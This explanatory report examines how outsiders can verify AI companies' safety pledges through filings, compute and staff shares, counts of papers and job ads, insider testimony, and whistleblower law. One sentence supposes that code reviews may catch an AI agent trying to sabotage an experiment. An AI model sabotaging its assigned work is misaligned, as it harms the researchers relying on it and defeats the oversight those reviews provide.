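*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the filing, lists ten takeaways, which include $131 billion in cash and roughly $800 billion in compute commitments but no sum for safety. Mowshowitz writes often about the dangers of AI and would probably have listed a clear safety budget, so the omission is mild evidence that the prospectus does not contain one. A reader could check the notes that explain the R&D line and any discussion of the company's public purpose. Quarterly filings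 are less likely to help because they usually repeat the same expense lines with shorter notes.

A new US accounting rule, ASU 2024-03 from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, requires listed companies to break their main expense lines down by type of cost, such as employee pay and depreciation, starting with annual reports for 2027. The reports should show how much of a company's R&D spending went on pay, but not how much of that pay went to safety researchers.

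Money that leaves the company is easier to follow. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, has initially committed $25 billion to health and "technical solutions to AI resilience". In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within twelve months, with AI resilience as a core focus. US charities have to publish tax returns that list many of their grants, so an outsider should be able to check a good part of that $1 billion. But the foundation did not say how it would divide the money between the two areas, and in its survey answer OpenAI gave no deadline for the other $24 billion. The foundation could say it had kept its pledge even if nearly all of the total went to curing diseases.

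### Why the shares differ

Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that Anthropic's staff cost more than $100,000 per person per month. At $100,000 a month, one employee costs $1.2 million a year, enough to rent about 68 H100s for the year at $2 an hour each. The imaginary company's 1,000 technical staff would cost $1.2 billion a year at this rate. Suppose the company also spends $4.8 billion a year on R&D compute, and safety has 10 percent of the staff but only 2 percent of the compute after the reorganisation. Safety then gets $120 million in pay and $96 million in compute, or 3.6 percent of the $6 billion total. The company could truthfully advertise safety's share as 10 percent, 3.6 percent or 2 percent, depending on whether it counts staff, total spending or compute.

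If staff and compute are the only costs, and safety researchers earn the same as everyone else on average, the three shares are related by a simple formula:

money share = (1 − k) × staff share + k × compute share

Here k is compute's share of R&D spending, which is 80 percent in the example. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report this number, which they call the capital share. They consider reporting it highly feasible because companies already track R&D costs for budgeting and tax. If a company published k, the staff share and the money share, a checker could work out the compute share, but only roughly. In the example, if the checker knew only that k was between 75 and 85 percent, the compute share could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 percent.

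Under this formula, safety's share of spending can also fall while its shares of staff and compute stay the same. If safety has 10 percent of staff and 2 percent of compute, and k rises from 80 to 90 percent because the company rents more chips, safety's share of spending falls from 3.6 to 2.8 percent.

A pledge of money suits grants to outside researchers, who can spend it on whatever they lack. Within a company, safety spending is a poor measure because a pay rise increases it without adding any research. A rise in the share price could do the same if the company pays its staff partly in shares. A pledge of staff suits work that depends mainly on people's judgement, such as planning evaluations or reviewing whether a model is safe to release. The company could meet it with inexperienced hires or leave the team short of compute, so the pledge should include a minimum amount of compute per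 researcher. A pledge of compute is the most direct way to support experiments on the largest models, provided there are enough people to use the compute.

### When AI agents do the research

Headcount becomes a weaker measure of research effort as AI agents take over more of the work, as Claude already has at Anthropic. If agents help some teams more than others, staff shares will misstate how the effort is divided. Suppose 40 of a company's 1,000 technical staff work on safety, and everyone is equally productive without agents. If agents then double the output of the other 960 but raise the safety team's by only 20 percent, safety still has 4 percent of the staff but produces about 2.4 percent of the work.

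Chan and colleagues think it plausible that AI tools speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because safety progress is harder to measure and so may be harder to automate. They suggest asking researchers on different teams how much the tools speed them up. Such surveys are cheap, but people are not very good at judging their own productivity.

Counting the agents as staff would not solve the problem, because a company can start a thousand copies of an agent and stop them within hours, so their number is a poor measure of how much work they do. The compute they use is a better measure, and a company can report it next to the number of human researchers. Human headcount will still matter for some time, since people set the direction of the research and check the results. Chan and colleagues expect that human labour may even become more valuable until AI can do the whole job.

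Engineers now spend part of their day reviewing code written by AI agents, which a company could also relabel as AI oversight and count as safety work. If 900 engineers at the imaginary company each spent a tenth of their time on such reviews, its reported safety staff would grow from 45 to 135 FTEs, or from 4.5 to 13.5 percent of its staff. Some of these reviews may catch an agent trying to sabotage an experiment, but most are probably the ordinary checks that any software company does before shipping a product.

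## Estimating safety effort from papers, job advertisements and staff profiles

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta don't disclose how many people work on safety. Outsiders instead estimate each company's safety effort from the papers its researchers publish, the vacancies on its careers page, and how its employees describe their jobs on LinkedIn.

### Counting papers

A checker can find safety's share of a company's published research by collecting everything the company published in a period, labelling each item as safety or something else, and dividing the number of safety items by the total. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* did this in January 2026 for three developers. It collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's, going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. An item counted as safety if Gemini-Flash-3,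 a Google language model, rated it more likely than not to be safety research, based on its title alone. The study then fitted a curve for each company that gives safety's share at each point in time.

People in the AI safety community generally expect Anthropic to do the most for safety, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind at about the same level. The study found that Anthropic's safety share had been falling while OpenAI's had been rising, and its author thought that someone judging only by recent output might rank the two equally. Google DeepMind's share rose slightly, though many of its papers were about applications and experimental capabilities. The study did not clearly confirm Anthropic's expected lead or establish a new ranking, because the companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly did.

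OpenAI's sample averaged only about six posts a year, so misclassifying one post changes its safety share for that year by about 17 percentage points. The same mistake changes the share by 6 points at Anthropic and by about 1 at Google DeepMind.

The study also missed some of Anthropic's safety work because it collected posts from the company's main research page but not from a separate site where its alignment researchers publish. Many safety posts appear only on that second site. If Anthropic's researchers used it more over time, part of the fall in Anthropic's measured share came from leaving it out.

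An earlier count shows how much these figures can depend on what is classed as safety research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 safety papers that the same three companies had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search a preprint server for titles with safety terms. Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about making models robust to unusual inputs and 9 about safety evaluations. One was about model organisms of misalignment, and none were about controlling AI systems that their developers can't trust. Training on human feedback is mixed-purpose work, so a strict checker might exclude the 31 papers on it and count only 49.

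A bug in the study's code made the first version leave out about a quarter of the relevant papers, and readers of that version could not have noticed the omission. The summary page of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which published the study, still gives the old total of 61.

The Future of Life Institute has a newer count that runs to the end of May 2026. It covers research relevant to extreme risks and leaves out the model cards that companies publish with each release, as well as papers on hallucinations.

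| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Alibaba had four papers over the whole period, and xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had none. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list up to July 2025 and mostly left out papers written with outside collaborators. The institute's staff added the rest, so a shift in the paper counts in mid-2025 could partly reflect the change in who compiled the list.

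The number of safety papers Anthropic published nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while the share of its posts that were about safety seemed to fall. Both can be true if the number of other posts grew even faster. A checker would therefore conclude that a company with this record had kept a promise to publish more safety research but broken a promise to maintain safety's share.

Small changes in the table could easily be due to chance. If papers appear independently of one another, two yearly counts typically differ by about the square root of their sum through chance alone. Google DeepMind's count fell by 4, from 13 to 9, which is less than the square root of 22 (about 4.7), so the fall could easily be luck. Anthropic's count rose by 13, from 7 to 20, which is about two and a half times the difference chance would typically produce.

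A broader definition of safety gives much larger numbers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) included work on bias, privacy and reliability. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, kept those with words such as "safety" or "evaluation" in the title or abstract, and had a language model check those papers, which left 1,178. They divided credit for joint papers by authorship, so OpenAI got half a paper if it employed two of the four authors.

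By this measure, safety made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. But Google DeepMind wrote 63 percent of the companies' papers, so the 16 percent mostly reflects its work. The paper gives two totals for the companies after splitting the credit, 1,527 and 1,272. The companies' 255 safety papers are 20 percent of the smaller total.

*Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, estimated that safety made up about 2 percent of all AI research worldwide. The base of the percentage matters even more here, because a developer that compared the safety share of its own blog posts with that figure would look extremely generous.

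### Counting job advertisements

Job advertisements are more up to date than papers. A checker downloads every open role from a company's careers page, removes duplicates and sorts the rest by reading their descriptions. Repeating this every week also shows how long each role stays open.

Recent counts of safety roles vary a lot. The job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, lists 39 roles in AI safety, policy and security at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In May, an anonymous analysis, *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), counted 58 trust and safety roles at OpenAI, along with 195 in sales. Trust and safety teams deal with problems such as fraud and abusive users, and the job board presumably leaves out many of their roles. In July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) found 32 openings at Anthropic just for stopping misuse of its models,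 including one for an analyst of radiological and nuclear harms. Someone counting only alignment research roles would exclude nearly all of these openings.

A count of job advertisements can also miss the roles a checker most wants to find if it puts them in the wrong category. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* reported that Anthropic had the most safety openings of the three labs and that OpenAI's safety openings were in ordinary security. But its "Safety/Security" category combined AI safety with trust and safety and security engineering, while alignment and interpretability went under "Research". The analysis would therefore have counted no safety openings at a company that advertised only for alignment researchers.

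The same analysis found that OpenAI's ten named research teams had only seven research postings between them, and that the alignment team wasn't hiring publicly. Its author suggested that the research teams were full, that they hired through private channels, or that OpenAI was turning from research to products. Counting advertisements doesn't show which of these is right. Private hiring is common in this field, and AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) notes that much senior hiring is never advertised.

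The number of advertisements also differs from the number of people a company will hire. Companies often post the same vacancy separately for San Francisco, New York and London. They keep "evergreen" advertisements open all year to collect applications, whether or not they have a position to fill. Some advertisements stay up because nobody suitable applies, and others because a manager lost the budget and nobody took the page down. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) warns that one listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none.

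Even a perfect count of vacancies measures hiring rather than team size. The number of open roles at any time is roughly the number of hires per month multiplied by the number of months it takes to fill a role. If each vacancy takes three months to fill, a safety team of 100 that replaces the 20 people who leave each year will have about five open roles. A team of 20 that replaces four people and doubles in size over a year needs 24 hires, so it will have about six open roles, more than the team of 100.

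The share of job advertisements that are for safety roles can also fall because another department grows. Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related roles rose from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic over the year to March 2026, and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. All research roles together made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. If a company keeps 30 safety roles open while its total openings grow from 300 to 700, the safety share falls from 10 to about 4 percent without any cut in safety hiring.

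A careful observer may still detect a real change over longer periods. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reported fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. The nonprofit read the roles individually, which is better than searching for keywords. A keyword search would include roles like the "strategic narrative and impact lead" that Marketing Brew found in 2026, a job helping to communicate OpenAI's safety efforts. However, 80,000 Hours cautioned that it had also become better at finding jobs.

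### Counting staff profiles

A headcount from public profiles comes closer to measuring a team's size. The checker searches LinkedIn for a company's current employees, reads their titles and descriptions, and marks those who seem to work on safety. Alternatively, the checker can list the people who wrote the company's recent safety papers and remove anyone who has left.

Staff profiles miss people who don't use LinkedIn or who have a generic job title. They also include people who left months ago and haven't updated their page. Author lists miss engineers who build safeguards without writing about them, and include people from other teams who helped with one experiment.

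Missing some safety staff and wrongly counting other staff can cancel out, making a bad method look accurate. Suppose a company has 2,000 technical staff, 100 of whom work on safety. A search finds 60 of them and wrongly includes 3 percent of the other 1,900, which is 57 people. The total of 117 is close to the truth, although almost half the people counted don't work on safety. If the company moves another 100 people into safety and the error rates stay the same, the search finds 120 safety staff and wrongly includes 54 others. The count rises to 174, an increase of 49 percent, although the number of safety staff has doubled.

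A checker can compare staff profiles with the author lists on papers to estimate how many people both miss. If profiles give 80 names, author lists give 50, and 40 names are on both, then the profile search found 40 of the 50 authors, or 80 percent. If it also found 80 percent of everyone else, the team has about 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 people. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will probably be too low for researchers, because those who publish are also more likely to keep a public profile. The checker also has to remove people who aren't on the team from both lists before making the estimate.

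In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column, Olson (2026) made what she called a "rough estimate" of safety staffing. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. According to the summary, she did not disclose how she counted or how she defined a safety role. The total includes sales and office staff, so safety staff would make up a larger share of technical staff alone, for instance about 7 percent if half of the employees were technical.

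Mentat's figure of roughly 200 for OpenAI can be partly checked against a statement from the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. The live blog *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reported that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, said about 200 people at the company work on safety. The two figures agree, but they may come from the same source. Kolter's total also includes people who write the rules for how models should behave and people who carry out investigations, so a count of only alignment researchers would be much smaller.

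### Do these proxies move with safety effort?

A useful proxy rises and falls with the amount of safety work a company does, and is hard to fake. Outsiders can test whether a proxy meets these conditions in the few cases where they know something about the actual amount.

By the Future of Life Institute's count, OpenAI published 2 safety papers in 2023 and 12 in 2024. Someone following only the papers would have thought that OpenAI's commitment was growing, but it disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024. Papers come out months after the research, so the 2024 figure may reflect the team's work before it closed. However, the count fell only to 9 in 2025, a drop that could be due to chance.

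Papers are no better for detecting small teams. The institute counted no papers from Z.ai, which reported 20 to 30 people across its safety-related teams in 2025, or from xAI, which reported four. A developer with no papers in the count could therefore have anywhere from a few safety staff to a few dozen, at least if some of them work on products.

Some of these proxies are much harder to fake than others. A company can post a job advertisement or change someone's title with almost no effort. A blog post takes perhaps a few weeks of one person's time, and researchers can split one project into three posts. Hiring 50 established safety researchers would cost about $60 million a year at Anthropic's reported average cost per employee. The company could still assign them to other work, but some of them would probably say so. Arrivals and departures of people with a record in safety research are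 therefore harder to fake than the other proxies, but they are few enough that one team's move can dominate a year's figures.

### Why Anthropic's papers and compute give different shares

Anthropic has disclosed that safety took about 6 percent of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026. Safety's share of the company's publications is much higher. The Future of Life Institute counted 38 Anthropic safety papers from 2023 to 2025, and *How much of AI labs' research is safety* collected 86 of the company's posts from 2021 to 2025. If all 38 papers were among the 86 posts, safety made up at least 44 percent of the posts. This figure is rough because some of the papers probably appeared elsewhere, and the compute measurement is more recent. But the gap is too large for these problems to explain fully.

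It helps to compare odds, meaning the amount of safety work divided by the amount of everything else:

publication odds = r × compute odds

Here r is how many times as often a unit of compute leads to a publication when it is used for safety as when it is used for other work. The publication odds are 38 ÷ 48, or 0.79, and the compute odds are 6 ÷ 94, or 0.064, so r is about 12.

Part of that factor arises because safety research needs less compute per person. If 15 percent of Anthropic's researchers worked on safety, as in the earlier invented example, the difference in compute per person would account for a factor of 2.8. The rest would mean that safety researchers publish about 4.5 times as often as their colleagues.

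Frontier developers publish little of the research that improves their main models, because competitors could copy it. Safety papers give away less and help a company's image. Delaney and colleagues expect a good reputation for safety to attract customers and talented staff. A paper that helps a company recruit may still be useful to other researchers, but a company that wants to look safe will publish its safety work first. Some mixed-purpose projects may also count as safety in the list of papers but not in the compute figure.

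Some safety work also goes unpublished. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing interpretability research is fairly harmless, while a paper on how a model resists attacks could help attackers. Some researchers may also not want to spend time writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues found four papers on moderation and filtering among the 1,178 in their data, although developers run such systems on their products every day. A count of papers could therefore stay the same even if a company doubled its safeguards team.

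This would matter little for tracking a company over time if r stayed the same, but r can change quickly. If Anthropic had published only half of its other 48 posts, its safety share would have been 61 percent instead of 44, without any additional research. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and say the company may be withholding papers for competitive reasons. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* adds that safety researchers there seemed to find it harder to get permission to publish. Google DeepMind's safety share will rise if it restricts capabilities papers more than safety papers, while restricting both equally will reduce the number of papers without changing the share.

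### Combining the proxies

A comparison of one company with itself requires r to stay fairly constant. A comparison of two companies requires it to be the same at both, which is much less likely when one publishes weather research and the other mostly announces products. So a checker should begin with a single company:

1. Choose the websites, the definition of safety and the classification method, and apply them to every year. If the method improves, reclassify the old items too.
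2. Record totals as well as shares.
3. Look for changes that would affect a proxy without affecting the work, such as a new website, a reorganisation or a stricter publication policy.
4. Check the order of events. When a company expands a team by hiring, advertisements should appear first, then new profiles, then papers perhaps a year later. A jump in papers without any earlier growth in staff is more likely to come from publicity or from a backlog of finished work.
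5. Compare companies last, and compare how much each has changed before comparing their levels.

Averaging the proxies into a single score would be a mistake because the same publicity effort can inflate all three. A company that starts promoting its safety work may publish more posts, advertise more safety roles and give more employees safety titles without devoting more resources to safety.

Proxies can reveal that a company broke a promise about something public. If it promised to publish its safety research, or a certain number of papers by a given date, a careful search can show that it didn't. A promise to build a new safety team is almost as easy to test. If a year later there are no advertisements, profiles or papers, and the company can't name anyone on the team, it very probably broke its promise.

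They can also show that a company has broken a promise to devote a large share of its staff to safety. Suppose the four companies in Olson's estimate had each promised that a fifth of their employees would work on safety. Together they would need about 2,200 safety staff. Even if Olson had missed two thirds of the safety staff, the true total would be only about 1,100, so at least one company would have broken its promise. If they had each promised 5 percent, they would need only 550. All four could have kept that promise if she had missed about a third of the safety staff, and her estimate isn't accurate enough to rule that out.

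Counts of papers, job advertisements and staff profiles can't show whether a company kept a promise of compute for safety, because a small team may use many chips and a large one may use few. They also can't show whether it kept a promise to spend money internally on safety or to have a small percentage of its staff work on it. A sudden fall in these counts is still a reason to ask the company for its records, and to ask people who have worked there what happened.

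## Weighing leaks, departures and sworn testimony

People who have worked on a company's safety team know how many chips the team asked for, how many it got and who turned down its requests, which counting papers or job advertisements cannot reveal. Its managers also see the budget and learn which projects the company puts ahead of theirs. Kahn's sources at OpenAI described refused requests and quarterly budgets. They also said that Sutskever was the only member of the Superalignment team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute, which a usage log would not show, and that he never returned to work after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023.

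Even a researcher inside the company may know the team's allocation but not the company's total. If a team has 3,000 chips and believes the company has secured 60,000, it will calculate its share as 5 percent. If the company has secured only 20,000, the share is actually 15 percent. Everyone on the team could make this mistake if they all took the total from the same internal presentation.

### Six questions about a statement

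A checker can grade an insider's statement by asking about:

- **Access:** Did the speaker see the allocation, or hear about it from someone else?
- **Specificity:** Does the statement include a number, date or event that the company's records could contradict?
- **Independence:** Could the speaker and the other sources be relying on the same meeting, document or person?
- **Motive:** What does the speaker gain if people believe the statement?
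- **Risk:** What could the speaker lose by making it?
- **Response:** Did the company deny the specific claim, and did it give figures?

A source's access to information and the specificity of the claim usually deserve the most weight. Motive is less useful for telling sources apart, because nearly everyone who knows a developer's compute budget has a motive to slant their account. Current staff often own shares in the company, and former staff often work for a competitor. An angry former employee who gives the date of a refused request is more useful than a neutral colleague who feels that safety was a low priority, because someone can look up the request but nobody can check the feeling.

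### Jan Leike's resignation

Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in the same week as him and explained why on X on 17 May 2024. He wrote mostly about priorities, saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about them "for quite some time" and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He complained only briefly about resources, saying that in recent months the team was "sometimes" struggling for compute and finding it harder to get its research done (CNN, 2024).

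As the team's co-leader, Leike had excellent access to information, but he didn't say how many chips or what share of compute the team received. He described only the previous few months, so his statement doesn't cover the second half of 2023. A team can also struggle for compute while getting everything it was promised, if it wants to run more experiments than its allocation can support. His statement is good evidence of a shortage, but showing that the pledge was broken also requires Kahn's sources, who compared the team's budget with the 20 percent.

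Leike took a risk by posting, because OpenAI's exit terms at the time threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. He also had a possible motive, since he joined Anthropic later that month. Altman and Brockman publicly thanked him and described how they planned to approach safety, but in the passages Kahn quotes, they did not dispute the shortage. A missing denial usually means little because companies often decline to comment, but it means more here because they chose to reply.

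The rest of the thread shows that Leike, a senior safety researcher, had lost confidence in the company's leaders. He could have written most of it even if they had given his team every chip they promised, for example because he thought they were releasing products too quickly.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's count

In August 2024 Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI governance researcher, said that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most economically valuable work. Only about 16 remained, according to Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, so nearly half had left within months.

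This is much more specific than Leike's statement, and outsiders can check part of it. Goldman's article names eight people who had left, in addition to Sutskever and Leike. Kokotajlo may also have counted himself, so three or four departures remain unnamed. The starting figure of 30 is harder to check because it depends on whom he regarded as working on AGI safety. If the group had numbered 50, 14 departures would have been 28 percent of it.

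Kokotajlo left in April, four months before the interview, so he could not have seen the later departures from inside, though he still had friends at the company. He also had a political reason to speak, because the California legislature was about to vote on an AI safety bill. A week earlier, he and another former employee, William Saunders, had written to the bill's sponsor to criticise OpenAI's opposition to it. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record, but did not address the count.

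The count shows that OpenAI lost many experienced people. It doesn't show how many safety staff the company had by August, because it follows one group and leaves out new hires. If OpenAI had hired ten replacements, it would have had 26 people doing this work. Goldman also reports that some Superalignment researchers moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects. The count therefore couldn't show whether OpenAI had kept a pledge to maintain a certain number of safety staff, and it is even less useful for checking a pledge of compute.

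The departures are better evidence about morale. If one in six people normally left each year, a group of 30 would lose about three in eight months. Losing 14 suggests something was wrong, and Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up", though he acknowledged he could not speak to everyone's reasons. He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AI's risks, with communications and lobbying staff gaining influence over what researchers could publish. If he was right, OpenAI's count of safety papers could have fallen even if its safety staff and compute had not.

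### Why six sources from one team are weaker than six independent ones

Suppose a checker initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company broke its pledge to a team. If the company did break it, each source has an 80 percent chance of saying so. If it didn't, each source still has a 40 percent chance of saying so, perhaps because they are resentful or mistaken about the total. One source who says the company broke the pledge therefore doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1. Six independent sources who all say so double the odds six times, to 64:1, a probability of 98 percent.

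If all six are repeating what one manager told them, they count as only one source, and the probability is only 67 percent. A checker usually can't tell whether this has happened, but even a small chance of it matters a lot.

| Chance that all six repeat one account | Odds that the company broke the pledge | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64:1 | 98% |
| 10% | 7.2:1 | 88% |
| 50% | 2.6:1 | 72% |
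| 100% | 2:1 | 67% |

The odds fall so quickly because, if the pledge was kept, six independent sources would all be wrong only about 0.4 percent of the time, whereas a single shared account would be wrong 40 percent of the time. Six people who agree on something false have therefore nearly always got it from the same source.

Kahn's sources were probably somewhere between these extremes. They all described one team, and they had all decided to talk to a reporter. But one of them disagreed with the others about when the shortage began, and people repeating a single account would be less likely to disagree. They also described events that several of them could have seen, such as the refusals of extra compute. Leike adds less than an independent seventh source would, because he ran the team and may have told its members about the budget. The New Yorker's later figure of 1 to 2 percent may also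 come from some of the same people. One person who prepared OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets would add more evidence than several more researchers from the team.

### What silence is worth

Most of the Superalignment team's roughly 25 members probably didn't talk to Kahn, but that doesn't mean they disagreed with those who did. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both.

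OpenAI had asked departing employees since at least 2017 to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 blog post. In later years, people who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed.

Suppose ten former employees would know if a company broke its pledge, and each would decide independently whether to complain in public. If each had a 50 percent chance of complaining about a broken pledge, all ten would stay quiet only about once in a thousand cases, so their silence would be strong evidence that the company had kept its word. If an exit agreement cut each person's chance of complaining to 2 percent, all ten would stay quiet 82 percent of the time, so their silence would be almost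 worthless as evidence.

The news site Vox revealed OpenAI's exit terms in May 2024. Altman said that he had not known about the threat to former employees' shares, that OpenAI had never carried it out and that the company would change its exit documents. OpenAI then emailed former employees to release them from the ban on criticism. Some emails released people from particular clauses, while others said that the company did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. One former employee wrote in a comment on the blog post that they had stayed quiet about being released because their email didn't lift the ban on mentioning the agreement. They spoke only after getting OpenAI's permission.

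The blog post proposed that everyone free of such terms say so publicly, which would make the others' silence easier to interpret. By then, only five people had reported that OpenAI had released them from the terms, and a few others, including Kokotajlo, had said they never signed.

These changes probably made former staff more willing to express opinions than to disclose figures. Another commenter, who had signed the agreement, thought that ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to prevent criticism, because they cover anything an employee observed inside the company, such as a compute budget. The commenter also mentioned informal pressures, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate with its critics. Other developers have used similar exit terms. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it had included non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and said it would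 not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

People who own shares in a company can also have a reason to keep quiet without any threat from it, because a scandal could make the shares worth less. Sutskever testified in 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He also runs a competing AI company, so he has financial reasons both to protect OpenAI's reputation and to damage it.

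### Letters, lawsuits and the Musk trial

Legislators and courts can sometimes obtain what former employees are afraid to reveal. The five senators who wrote to OpenAI in 2024 could only request information, so OpenAI could answer without giving a percentage. A congressional committee with subpoena power could have demanded the quarterly budgets.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The filing included a declaration by Todor Markov, a former researcher who had moved to Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reports that Markov accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the exit agreements. Markov inferred that Altman was probably lying about other important matters, including how sincerely OpenAI was committed to its charter.

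Markov could have heard Altman's assurances to staff firsthand, but he is also one of the eight departed employees named in Goldman's article, so the declaration and Kokotajlo's account may not be fully independent. Even if Altman lied about the exit agreements, that would be only weak evidence about how much compute a team received. The judge rejected the brief because its factual claims didn't help her decide the legal questions at that stage.

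Musk's central claim was that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the charitable mission he had funded. The newsletter Sources reported that the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence before the trial in spring 2026, including parts of depositions (sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial) by Altman, Sutskever, Brockman and Murati. Murati's is a good place to look for evidence on compute allocation, because Kahn's sources said she was involved in refusing the team's requests. Sutskever's is available as plain text in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. A checker should search these documents for "Superalignment", "flex" and "20%" as well as "compute", because many mentions of compute will probably be about fundraising, where OpenAI's need for it was the main argument for raising so much money.

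News coverage of the trial does not appear to include any figure for safety's share of compute, though several witnesses came close to the subject:

- Sutskever said that the Superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term". WIRED's report of his testimony does not mention how much compute it received.
- Rosie Campbell, who had worked on preparing for AGI, described how OpenAI closed her team in 2024. When OpenAI's side asked her about compute, she agreed that commercial products needed it, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", Piedmont Exedra reported.
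- Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, said that other teams were doing some of the research of the teams it had disbanded, as Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge's live blog. This fits OpenAI's position that the pledge covered the whole company, but doesn't show how much compute those teams had.

The absence of a figure is not evidence that OpenAI kept its promise. Witnesses answer only what lawyers ask, and the case was about Musk's donations, not the 2023 pledge. Lopatto and Field reported that when Musk's lawyers wanted to ask about AI safety one morning, the judge warned them they risked contempt. The jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether the company had neglected its mission. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

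A lawsuit about the pledge itself would be more likely to produce the budgets. If investors claimed that a developer had misled them about its safety spending, for example, their lawyers could demand the records and question the people who kept them.

### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model causing deaths after its developer loses control of it. Developers can't punish these employees for reporting dangers or use contracts to stop them from doing so. The employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate.

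The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Among other things, the act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it prohibits materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks.

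Breaking a resource pledge does not by itself meet either condition, so whether the act protects someone who reports it depends on the circumstances.

| What the employee reports | Is the report likely to be protected? |
|---|---|
| The company promised 20 percent in a blog post and delivered 2 percent | No |
| The company wrote the same promise into its safety framework and delivered 2 percent | Yes, because it must follow the framework |
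| The company says it spent 20 percent on preventing catastrophes, but its logs show 2 percent | Probably, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith |
| A lack of compute led the company to skip tests, and the employee believes that the model could help someone build a biological weapon | Probably, if the danger is specific and substantial |

OpenAI's 2023 pledge resembles the promise in a blog post. The act also doesn't protect people who go to journalists or post on social media, so it would not have covered Kahn's sources or Leike's thread. It may not cover the people with the best evidence, because someone who assigns chips to teams or prepares the compute budget could know exactly how much compute went to safety without having any responsibility for safety incidents.

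Other laws fill part of this gap. California protects employees in any job who report a suspected violation of the law to the authorities, but breaking a voluntary promise is usually legal. At a listed company such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, an employee who believes that false safety figures have misled investors can report this to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Federal rules prohibit companies from using confidentiality agreements to prevent such reports. A developer could also enable its safety staff to report a shortfall by writing its resource pledge into its safety framework, because breaking the pledge would then violate SB 53.

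## Asking whether the safety work would have been done anyway

A leaked budget or a sworn witness can reveal how much compute a safety team received, but rarely how much it would have received if the company had never made a pledge. The difference between these two amounts is the pledge's additionality:

additional spending = actual spending − baseline

The baseline is an estimate of what the company would have devoted to safety without the pledge. A company that already gives safety 10 percent of its compute, and intends to continue, can pledge 10 percent and keep the pledge every year without changing anything it does.

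Suppose a company reports 20 units of safety compute in the first year of its pledge. It used 12 to make its product more reliable, which customers pay for, and 3 to run tests that the law requires. It had reason to do this work even without the pledge, so the baseline is 15 units and the other 5 are additional.

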